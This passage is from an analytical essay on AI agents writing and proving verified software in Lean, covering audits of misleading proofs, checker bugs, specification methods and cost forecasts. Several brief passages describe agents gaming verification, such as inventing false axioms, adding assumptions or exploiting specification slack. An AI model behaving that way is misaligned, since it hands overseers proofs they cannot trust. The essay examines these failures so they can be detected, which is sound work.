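One of their examples finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For 3, 1, 2, 5 the answer is 3, from 1, 2, 5. The original function goes through the list and tries both taking and skipping each number. On an increasing list of n numbers, it explores 2ⁿ paths. The agent's version works backwards and records the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each position:

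| Position starts with | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest from here | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The answer is the largest entry in the table, and the number of steps grows only with n². On the test inputs, this version ran more than 4,000 times as fast as the original function. The proof was the hard part because the two functions work so differently. The agent proved a lemma that links each table lookup to the original function's result for the rest of the list, whatever number came before.

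With GPT-5.6 Sol, agents found faster functions and proved them equal for 156 of the 189 programs in VERINA. The average speedup was 1.85-fold, but the median was only 1.12-fold, because a few enormous gains pulled the average up. (All the averages here are geometric means.)

Ye and colleagues then ran the agents on 17 of the applications that Aqueduct had ported to Lean. The agents chose functions to improve and produced 92 proved replacements, with an average speedup of 1.86. The applications themselves sped up by only 1.12, mostly because the replaced functions account for only part of the running time. If a function takes 20% of the running time and becomes twice as fast, the whole program takes 80% + 10% = 90% as long as before, a speedup of 1.11. The agents also could not improve the code that reads files or uses the network, because Lean does not define what those operations do.

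Even after these improvements, the Lean applications took about seven times as long as the original C, C++, Go or Rust programs on average, and they beat the originals in only three of 51 scenarios. For anyone hoping to replace existing software, this slowdown matters more than the 12% gain. The proofs also relate only the two Lean versions to each other. Nobody has proved that the first Lean version matches the original, so an error introduced during the port would remain in the optimised version despite the proof.

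Ye and colleagues suggest a way to avoid both problems for Rust. The tool Aeneas can translate a subset of Rust into Lean. An agent could then rewrite a Rust function and prove that the Lean translations of the old and new versions are equal. People would still run Rust code, at Rust's speed, but they would have to trust the translation.

The most basic drawback of this method would remain, because a replacement proved equal to the original keeps the original's mistakes. A faster function proved equal to Java's old binary search would have to fail on the same billion-element lists. An exact replacement for CPython would have to reproduce every crash and memory error that Andrews and Zhang found.

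The obvious remedy is to require equality only where the old behaviour is worth keeping:

f(x) = g(x) for every input x that satisfies P.

Someone then has to define P, which means deciding which old behaviours are bugs. That is easy for a crash but harder for an odd result that some users may depend on. In the CompCert port, for example, one test program uses a reserved name. The original CompCert silently produces wrong output for this program, while the Lean version refuses to compile it. Most people would call that an improvement, but it fails a test for exact agreement.

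Requiring exact equality can also be too strict because of rounding. On a computer, (a + b) + c can give a slightly different result from a + (b + c), so an agent can't reorder a sum even if nobody would notice the difference. Accepting any result within a small tolerance would allow the reordering, but Ye and colleagues warn that each such relaxation makes the specification partial again, and an agent might use the slack to drop something that matters.

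Developers can avoid inheriting mistakes by writing their own specification and using the old program only for comparison. *Keel* (2026) does this for a component of the Linux kernel that checks safety certificates of small programs before the kernel runs them. Its developers proved that their checker accepts only valid reasoning, then fed about 64 million altered certificates to both it and the existing checker. Keel never crashed or hung. Some inputs triggered undefined behaviour in the existing checker, and others could halt a machine configured to stop at warnings. When the existing checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, the developers inspected the step by hand, since either the existing checker had a bug or Keel's specification was too narrow.

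This takes more work than declaring the old program correct, but for some components the specification is short. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) verified a bitset, which stores a set of small numbers as individual bits. Two 64-bit integers can hold any set of numbers from 0 to 127, and combining two sets takes one "or" operation on each pair of integers. The specification is that the bitset behaves like a mathematical set. Crichton wrote most of it by hand and left most of the proofs to AI.

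## Audits: how a proof that passes the checker can still mislead

A bitset has a short specification, and Crichton wrote most of it by hand. Many AI-written proofs depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and the same agents often wrote the definitions, the theorem and the proof. When a checker accepts such a proof, the reasoning is almost certainly valid, but the proof can still mislead people in five ways. It may prove a different theorem from the one they wanted, prove something empty or too weak, describe the program or the machine wrongly, rely on extra axioms, or exploit a bug in the checker.

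### The wrong theorem

On the Xena blog, Buzzard gives a deliberately flawed Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but Buzzard's version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, because its truth matters only once someone submits a proof.

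People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the Lean version had the right condition on a, b and c but covered only exponents divisible by 4. Fermat could prove that case, so a checker would accept a fairly easy proof under the name of the full theorem.

Anyone who knows Lean can catch such errors in a two-line statement, but many statements are far longer. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. This is reasonable because an error in the definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. Software specifications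 rarely have this protection, because leaving out a requirement makes the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code leaves out the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, and Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers who see Lean code next to a paper may infer that the code proves the main theorem.

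A written proof and a Lean proof of the same result can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a mismatch means that Lean has not checked the argument people read, though it does not make the Lean theorem false. This matters less for software, where users need the theorem and seldom read a written proof.

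Their more general result is relevant to software, though. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in a technical sense, than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit applies to methods that must succeed on every possible text. We can infer little from it about how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary requirements, and a translator who is unsure can ask the person who wrote the requirements.

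### Empty and weak theorems

Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The test includes a deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated the claim but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The theorem therefore applies to no value of x, so anyone can prove it with 51 or any other number in its place.

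The same thing can happen in software. If a search function's precondition requires the list to be empty and to contain the key, any code would pass the checker. In a real system the contradiction might be between two conditions in different files, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

FaithformBench found silent corrections of this kind in all the specially trained translators it tested, most often in those best at translating correct statements. Tolmach and Klaus cite two other studies. In one, an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level Lean statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful. In the other, language models wrote Verus specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other models that judged these specifications missed a quarter of the failures. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but compiling is poor evidence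 that a statement is the right one.

A theorem can also hold for real inputs and still require too little of the program. Philipp's SSH program passed its proofs with two fields in the wrong order because no contract specified the order.

### The wrong model

When agents write a model of a program and prove things about it, the proof covers the real program only if the two match. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, which agree on changes through a protocol called Raft. Claude returned more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

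An AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a similar system, had a subtler fault. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader and can change their votes. The real code keeps one vote per server and overwrites it with each new one, while the model added each vote to a set and never removed any. If a server voted for A and then for B, the model would still contain its vote for A. Across leading AI models, the specifications in this test scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

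One remedy is to have a fixed program do the translation, using rules for each construct in the language. The translator can have bugs too, but fixing a rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it, whereas fixing an AI-written model corrects only that model. Developers can also run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results, as Andrews and Zhang did for CPython.

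An inaccurate model of a program can still be very good for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. Developers can confirm a suspected bug by running the program, so it doesn't matter much if the model that led them to it was wrong. But running the program can't confirm that no bugs are left.

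### Extra axioms

A false axiom, like those CryptoProver's agent invented, can make anything provable. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so this failure is among the easiest to detect.

The list of axioms a proof relies on needs some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line proof that relied on two of Lean's standard axioms under one version of Lean and three under the next, although the file hadn't changed. The newer version used a different library lemma for one step. The extra axiom was harmless, but it made a page that listed only two incorrect.

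### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing had found no exception. Kumar's file contained no placeholders for unproved steps and Lean accepted it, but the proof was wrong.

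De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the fault to the way Lean's kernel handled nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type to deal with the nesting. If a parameter appeared in none of the type's fields, it was left out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage catches ill-formed expressions. Only a program that sent definitions directly to the kernel could. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

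The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean written in Rust. It checked the spot that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof happened to use an expression that both kernels wrongly accepted. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) is harsher about independent checkers. Paulson, who writes about the rival assistant Isabelle, knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs for these checkers also takes a lot of memory, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either.

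De Moura's account, published two days later, gives a partial answer. After the Collatz episode, an OpenAI researcher helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security. It found several more programming mistakes, which nobody had used to pass off a false theorem, and nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker does protect against many kernel bugs, provided the checkers are different. Another alternative kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had ported that part of the code.

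These were mistakes in programs, not in Lean's logic. Earlier work showed that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, extended with an assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows more precisely that a statement in second-order arithmetic, a language for describing numbers and sets of numbers, is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in that extended set theory. Most claims about what a program computes can be written in this language, so a hidden flaw in the logic is a much smaller worry than a bug in the code that implements it.

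Lean's developers have responded by verifying the checkers themselves. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory has none. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

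That proof assumes that Lean's compiler and runtime work. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows how a bug in Lean's low-level code for cutting pieces out of text made Lean display a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem as correct, although the kernel had no fault. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Rust's runtime is unlikely to have exactly the same bug as Lean's, so a false proof would be unlikely to pass both versions.

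The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own consistency proof, which is somewhat circular. This would cause harm only if a kernel bug hid a mistake in a proof that nobody had built to exploit it, which seems very unlikely. Size is a more practical concern, since De Moura says the current way of running external checkers will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some mathematicians are planning.

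It is uncertain how much agents might exploit such bugs on their own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, but had not seen any agent try to exploit one in Lean without explicit instructions. Agents have more often tried simpler shortcuts, such as adding an assumption, which automatic checks can block.

### Four questions for AI-written Lean code

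Buzzard's post for Xena sets out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it should?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Buzzard adds that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet worked through all of these questions, though he has no reason to think the answers would be bad. Lean code can run programs as it compiles and could in theory delete files, so it should be compiled in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer.

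A tool called comparator automates most of this. It takes one file with the intended statement, which people have reviewed, and another with the untrusted proof. It checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms. Its public website also runs nanoda by default. Keles calls comparator the emerging standard for new Lean proofs, and Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization accepts only solutions that pass it. But somebody still has to check that the reviewed statement matches what people meant, because comparator can't.

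For a small audit in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compiled cleanly. One contained a genuine proof, five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appeared to prove that 1 is prime. Checking the list of axioms exposed two of the six false proofs, and rechecking with the kernel exposed another. The remaining three passed every checker because they used misleading definitions, which could be caught only by reading them.

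In the other audit, Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files, none of which was designed to mislead. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The proofs were fine, but the sentences describing them were often wrong. That pattern fits OpenAI's papers too, although these files come from only one site.

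The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is close to the ideal case. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted it. Mathlib contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make it easier to prove. Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who ran most of the checks, does not understand the argument but has more confidence in it than in any other proof.

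### The case against "formally verified software"

Few programs have a specification that experts reviewed before anyone tried to prove it. Keles therefore wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" as soon as possible and to state which properties of which program they have verified. The phrase did little harm when proofs took years, because researchers staked their reputations on choosing a theorem worth proving, and other experts reviewed the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which is more than reviewers can keep up with.

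Keles also points out that a bug report from a test is a claim about one run of a program, which anybody can repeat. A proof covers all runs, and a mistake in any definition behind it can undermine the whole claim. Keles is optimistic about formal verification overall but doubts that it makes sense for user-facing software, because the quality of a user interface depends on taste, whereas a database's job can be specified exactly.

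Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that making proofs easier to produce has moved the bottleneck to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells this expertise, but the failures described above mostly support their argument. The seL4 kernel fits it too, since its developers spent years working out what to prove.

Proofs about machine code address part of this criticism, since nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles accepts this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust large models of the processor and of Linux.

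Another reply is to keep the trusted part small enough to read. This works for Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis and for a bitset, but it is harder for the Signal proof, which has 26,000 trusted lines.

Keles's advice on wording seems right, and it would cost very little to follow. Even careful announcements can suggest too much. Anthropic introduced its 123 libraries by saying that we need ways to prove code free of bugs and that formal verification could provide this guarantee, but its no-crash theorem rules out only certain kinds of bug. (Keles gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit for listing the limits of their proofs.)

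However, this bottleneck doesn't apply to every property. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from rules specific to one program, such as that every voter can vote only once. The bottleneck is real for the specific rules. But experts can define a universal property such as memory safety once for a language or a processor, review the definition thoroughly, and reuse it for thousands of programs, so cheaper proofs help directly with these properties.

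### What a no-crash theorem leaves open

A program that breaks such a rule may run perfectly smoothly:

```
cast(voter, choice)
  if voter is not registered then reject
  total[choice] := total[choice] + 1
  exit normally
```

If `choice` is always a valid position and the totals have enough room to grow, this program never crashes or accesses memory it shouldn't. An agent could prove a true no-crash theorem for it, even though the program lets a registered voter vote a hundred times.

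Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about mistakes of this kind, known as logic bugs, in which a program's behaviour conflicts with the unwritten rules for how it should work. In software testing, an oracle is a way of telling whether a run went wrong. A crash is an oracle that works for any program, so fuzzing tools can test thousands of libraries without information about what each one is for. These tools miss logic bugs, which rarely cause a crash. Anthropic's proofs for the 123 libraries also miss them wherever a harness checks only for crashes.

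The study came from the same Anthropic team as those proofs, about six weeks later. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that developers can start looking for logic bugs without first writing a full specification. But a search that finds no bugs doesn't show that there are none. To rule out double voting, someone has to state and prove that each voter has at most one accepted vote.

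### Turning intentions into specifications

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026), of Microsoft Research, argues that automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications a computer can check will decide whether AI makes software more reliable or merely more abundant. Even simple requests can be ambiguous. A program asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will pick one reading, and its code will look fine even if the user meant the other.

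Lahiri argues that developers can choose how much to specify, depending on how serious a mistake would be. A specification can be just a few tests. A condition that the program checks each time it runs is stronger, and a contract in a language such as Dafny or Verus, which a verifier proves for all inputs, is stronger still. The strongest specifications, written in specialised languages, are complete enough for a tool to generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen used one such language to produce verified parsers for 20 standard network formats.

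TiCoder requires little effort from the user. It has a language model write several versions of a program, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. If the user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every version that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but that is a large improvement for answering a few yes-or-no questions.

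For a full contract, someone also has to check the contract. Lahiri describes two measures that need only examples of inputs and correct outputs, so developers can use them before any program exists. A specification S is sound on a set of examples T if

S(i, o) is true for every input i and correct output o in T.

To measure completeness, a tool alters the correct outputs and counts the fraction of wrong ones that S rejects. In one of Lahiri's cases, GPT-4 had written a specification for the shared-elements problem, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every number in the result to appear in both lists, and no number to appear twice. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. Here is how the specification handles some altered answers:

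| Result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 5 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

GPT-4's specification catches only two of the four wrong answers. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version requires that a number be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. The experts had missed this flaw, which suggests that reading a specification is not enough to catch its errors, even when it is two lines long.

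Besides altering outputs, developers can plant bugs in the program itself, as Google DeepMind did with Signal's code. If the theorem can still be proved with a harmful bug in place, the specification is too weak. Both methods depend on choosing realistic mistakes, because a specification may reject every randomly altered number and still accept an error that a programmer or an AI model would actually make.

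A reviewer can also test the specification directly by trying to write a useless program that satisfies it, or by trying to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. The second test would have exposed the theorem about 3ˣ = 5 immediately. AI agents seem well suited to this work, even though language models missed a quarter of the bad Verus specifications when they acted as judges. If an agent gets an obviously useless program past the verifier, reviewers can see that the specification is too weak without relying on the agent's judgment.

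None of these methods can supply a requirement that no one has thought of, since only the user knows what the program is for. Also, nearly all the evidence so far comes from small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists side effects, concurrency and changes to existing code among the open problems, and asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that responds to events in no fixed order.

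## Cost measurements and forecasts

People have to decide what to prove, and review the answer, however cheap the proof itself becomes. A price per proof therefore leaves out part of the cost of a verified system, which has six components:

| Component | What it pays for | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | writing, testing and reviewing the theorem | once per program, and when requirements change |
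| Machine model | describing the processor and operating system, or the language | once per platform |
| Proof search | the agents' attempts | once per program and property |
| Proof checking | computer time for the checker | at every attempt and every independent recheck |
| Repetition | repairing proofs after the code or compiler changes | at every release |
| Adoption | integration, speed, retraining, persuasion | once per user or organisation |

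Leip points out that the checker and the machine model only have to be built once and can be shared by many programs, and that the statements specific to one program have far fewer lines than the proofs. However, people have to read the statements, but not the proofs. Signal's proof depends on about 26,000 trusted lines. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them once. People also have to read the tests because, as Philipp warns, an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same mistaken assumption into both.

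A shared machine model also doesn't make the proofs shareable. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified just-in-time compiler, which turns a program into machine code as the program runs. Its proof for RISC-V has about 221,000 lines of Lean, and supporting x86 took another 264,000.

### Why cheap proof search is not enough

Suppose proof search makes up 80% of the cost of a verified system and everything else 20%. If search becomes a hundred times cheaper, a system that used to cost $100 costs

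$20 + $80/100 = $20.80,

so the total falls by a factor of about 4.8. Free proofs would reduce it only fivefold. For a larger drop, the other components have to become cheaper as well. If they also fell fivefold, the total would be $4.80, a reduction of about 21 times.

The 80% is only an illustration, but it seems reasonable given that seL4 took 11 person-years of proof, nine of tool-building and two of design and coding. If a project can reuse the tools, the proof is 85% of the work. If it has to build them, the proof is half the work, and a hundredfold fall in proof costs would only roughly halve the total.

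Accounting for repeated releases can make the calculation more or less favorable. If each new release requires redoing a fraction f of the proof, n releases after the first version bring the total proof work to 1 + nf times the original amount. With monthly releases for five years and a tenth of the proof redone each time, the total is 1 + 60 × 0.1 = 7 times the original work. Most of the proof work then comes after the first version, so agents that can repair proofs cheaply save more than a calculation based on the first version alone would show. They don't save reviewers any time if the specification also has to change.

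### What the agents' work costs

The smallest proofs now cost a few dollars at most. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) tested several systems with a limit of $30 and five hours per function, or $60 and eight hours per task drawn from whole code repositories. Its own system, CoCo-Prover, and ordinary coding agents proved some problems for under $0.50 each. Another method, given a single attempt with a model such as Gemini-3.5-Flash, failed on those problems with a budget of $5. How a system organises its attempts can therefore affect the price as much as the model does. The median cost on VeriContest, $1.20 per proof, is in the same range.

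For real code, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of Rust, starting from scratch, with large differences between algorithms and models. Kleppmann puts seL4's proof at half a person-day per line. At an assumed $800 a day, that is $400 a line, so $4 a line would be a hundredfold saving. But this comparison favors the AI agents, because cryptographic functions have public standards and little concurrency, and the bill for model usage excludes the cost of the people who wrote the instructions and checked the specifications. Still, the hundredfold fall in the price of proof search seems to have happened already for code of this kind.

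The best-documented cost for a larger program comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes how Claude agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching. The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. That is very low for a verified kernel, but the figure is misleading because a subscription charges a flat monthly fee and the agents used a very large number of tokens.

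They produced 235.3 million tokens of output and read 174.3 billion tokens of input. About 98.6% of the input came from a cache, which stores text the model has already processed so that it can reread the text at a lower price. Companies that use models at scale normally pay by the token. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives the prices needed to convert the counts into dollars:

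| | Tokens | At Opus 5 prices | At Opus 5.5 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 235.3 million | $5,900 | $4,700 |
| New input | 2.5 billion | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| Cached input | 171.8 billion | $85,900 | $34,400 |
| Total | | about $104,000 | about $49,000 |

These totals are rough, since they ignore the surcharge for writing to the cache and the agents may have used other models. But they suggest that the $3,000 understates the price of the computing by a factor of 15 to 35. Most of the bill is for rereading, because an agent working on a long proof sends its accumulated history back to the model at every step. Shortening these histories would therefore save more money than shortening the proofs.

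The project also took a lot of human attention. People sent the agents 6,058 prompts over 492 sessions. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and most were simple orders to finish a particular proof. The long ones settled questions of design, such as which abstraction to use. If each prompt took five minutes, including the time to read what the agent had done, the total would be about 500 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $50,000, about as much as the tokens would cost at Opus 5.5 prices. Even so, three months of one person's time plus $49,000 is a tiny fraction of seL4's 20 person-years. (xv6 is a simpler kernel, and its developers never had to make it fast enough to sell.)

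### Savings from better models, shared lemmas and specifications

Anthropic measured two savings in its project with Theorem. One Claude model needed about 40% fewer tokens than another to finish half of a set of 36 proof tasks. Sharing lemmas saved about 17%. If the two savings are independent, together they would cut the cost by about half (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5).

The first measurement covers only the half of the tasks that the models finished fastest, presumably the easier ones. The hardest tasks could account for most of the cost of a whole library, and a model that is 40% cheaper on easy proofs might save much more on hard ones, or nothing. The 17% saving is lower than one might expect, given that each of the project's binaries contains its own copy of the C library functions it uses. Better ways to reuse proofs about those functions may well save more.

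Supplying a specification also saves tokens. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix reported problems in real software and prove the fixes correct. With a specification supplied, Claude Opus 4.8 used 389,000 input tokens per problem solved, compared with 517,000 in a similar setting without one. Requiring a proof as well as supplying the specification changed the token count by less than 6%. Once a fix has been specified, proving it correct therefore adds little to the cost of running the model, at least for changes of this size.

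The verifier's running time did go up. In one setting it came to 139 hours of computing, more than in any other.

### The time it takes to check a proof

Checking proofs is slow but cheap. According to Anthropic, checking one of its finished proofs takes between 30 minutes and several hours. Checking all 239 once therefore takes at least about 120 hours of machine time, which costs about $240 at an assumed $2 an hour for a large rented computer. Even ten times that would be small compared with the cost of finding the proofs.

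Developers would notice the delay more than the cost. On many projects, they run tests after every change and expect results within minutes, and few would wait three hours to learn whether a one-line fix had broken a proof. They could check proofs overnight or only before a release, but then they would learn about a broken proof long after making the change that broke it.

*SafeJIT* shows how a design can reduce the wait for proofs to be rechecked. Its developers compile every code generator as a separate function with its own proof, so after a change to one function, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof and can reuse its saved results for the other files. Existing libraries are rarely organised this way, and an optimising compiler can merge several functions into one, which makes their proofs depend on each other.

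### Two forecasts made before the 2026 results

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that formal verification was about to become vastly cheaper and would probably go mainstream in the foreseeable future. Specialists still had to guide the models, but he could imagine full automation within a few years. People would then describe the properties they wanted and ignore the AI-written code, as programmers now ignore the machine code their compilers produce.

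A year later, Kleppmann's prediction about cost looks right, and it came true faster than he seems to have expected. Automation is nearly complete for proofs of single functions with a given specification. Larger projects still depend on people. For example, xv6 took thousands of prompts, although most needed little expertise. A future in which nobody has to read the code is still far off, given the bugs that survived Philipp's proofs.

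Whether formal verification has gone mainstream depends on what "mainstream" means. Keles, who had made a similar prediction in the same month, wrote in November 2026 that it has. The evidence is a sharp rise in the number of verification start-ups, public enthusiasm from leaders of several popular coding tools, and commercial work such as Harmonic's verification of C programs and hardware designs. This shows that many more people are interested and that some customers are paying, but it reveals little about how much of the software people run has a proof.

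Formal models can also be useful before anyone finishes a proof. Tolmach and Klaus note that once a model exists, developers can run it as a reference for fuzzing, testing new versions and generating code. Kleppmann compared the cost of proofs with the cost of the bugs they remove, and these uses add to the benefits.

A more cautious forecast came from *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, which expected AI to speed up verification by three to ten times over the next few years. It assumed that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the code, and took seL4 as its reference point. With a speed-up of s, a program of n lines then takes

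20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years.

A program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years without AI and 200 with a tenfold speed-up. The forecast's upper limit for a major effort is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into Linux. That would be enough for programs of very roughly 100,000 lines without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and a million with a hundredfold speed-up.

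By the end of 2026, the expected speed-up was already too low for small programs with clear specifications. Even Philipp's more conservative factor of 20 is twice the top of the expected range, though it is based on one comparison. The square law is harder to dismiss. It comes from a few projects that people proved by hand, mainly parts of seL4, but *SafeJIT* fits the same pattern. Its first version had 4,400 lines of C, with 45 lines of proof for each line of C. At 6,500 lines of C, it had 75, and the proof grew fastest where the developers had added optimisations. One project can't separate the effects of size and more complicated code, and the two figures may not cover the same processors.

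As with Heiser's modules, the square law predicts far less work for software that comes in separate pieces. Without AI, a million lines would take 200,000 person-years as one program but only 2,000 as a hundred independent libraries. This difference matters greatly for the most ambitious forecast so far, which covers a whole collection of software.

### Theorem's forecast

Theorem, Anthropic's partner on the 123 libraries, has also estimated the cost of verifying much larger projects. According to secondary reports, it estimates that verifying OpenSSL, an encryption library that protects much of the internet's traffic, would cost about $220,000, or about $14 for each of the nearly 16,000 other software packages that depend on it. Theorem also forecasts that by the end of 2027, it will be possible to verify 95% of the machine code in the Nix software collection for about $134 million. Nix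 is a system for installing software, and its collection includes most well-known open-source programs. The forecast depends on AI capability doubling every two months.

Theorem sells verification, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers and investors that large projects will soon be affordable. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* announced its launch as a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Its founders, Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, also co-wrote Anthropic's article about the libraries. Few people know more about what such proofs cost, so the numbers shouldn't be rejected because of this interest, but the assumption that drives them deserves scrutiny.

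The period from late October 2026 to the end of 2027 is about 14 months. If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(14/d) in that time. The last column of this table shows the price of the Nix project if the forecast of $134 million includes the full gain from two-month doubling, and if a doubling in capability halves the price:

| Capability doubles every | Gain in 14 months | Price of the Nix project |
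|---|---|---|
| two months | 128 times | $134 million |
| four months | 11 times | $1.5 billion |
| eight months | 3.4 times | $5.1 billion |

A small change in the assumed trend therefore changes the price more than tenfold, and the evidence for the trend is limited. Theorem bases it on models released within five months of one another, so one unusually good model near the end could make the trend look much steeper. Even if Theorem's estimate is right, those five months contain only two and a half doublings, and the forecast assumes seven more.

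Anthropic's 36 tasks give a way to check this. A 40% saving in tokens means that the same budget buys 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as many proofs. At one doubling every two months, an improvement of that size should arrive about every six weeks. Keeping up that pace for 14 months would be extraordinary, but not absurd by the standards of 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only a few weeks after Fable 5.1, and claims that typical jobs cost about 40% less on it than on Opus 5. The change in prices may matter even more for long proofs. In the xv6 calculation, switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 prices more than halves the bill, even without any improvement in the model, because the price of cached input fell by 60%, according to Franzen.

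Price cuts of this kind can't continue at the same rate for long, since each cached token still takes some computing. A newer model might also be able to prove theorems that its predecessor could not prove at any price, and comparing token counts on tasks that both can finish would not measure that improvement. Theorem's trend could therefore be right even if token use alone fell more slowly than the trend.

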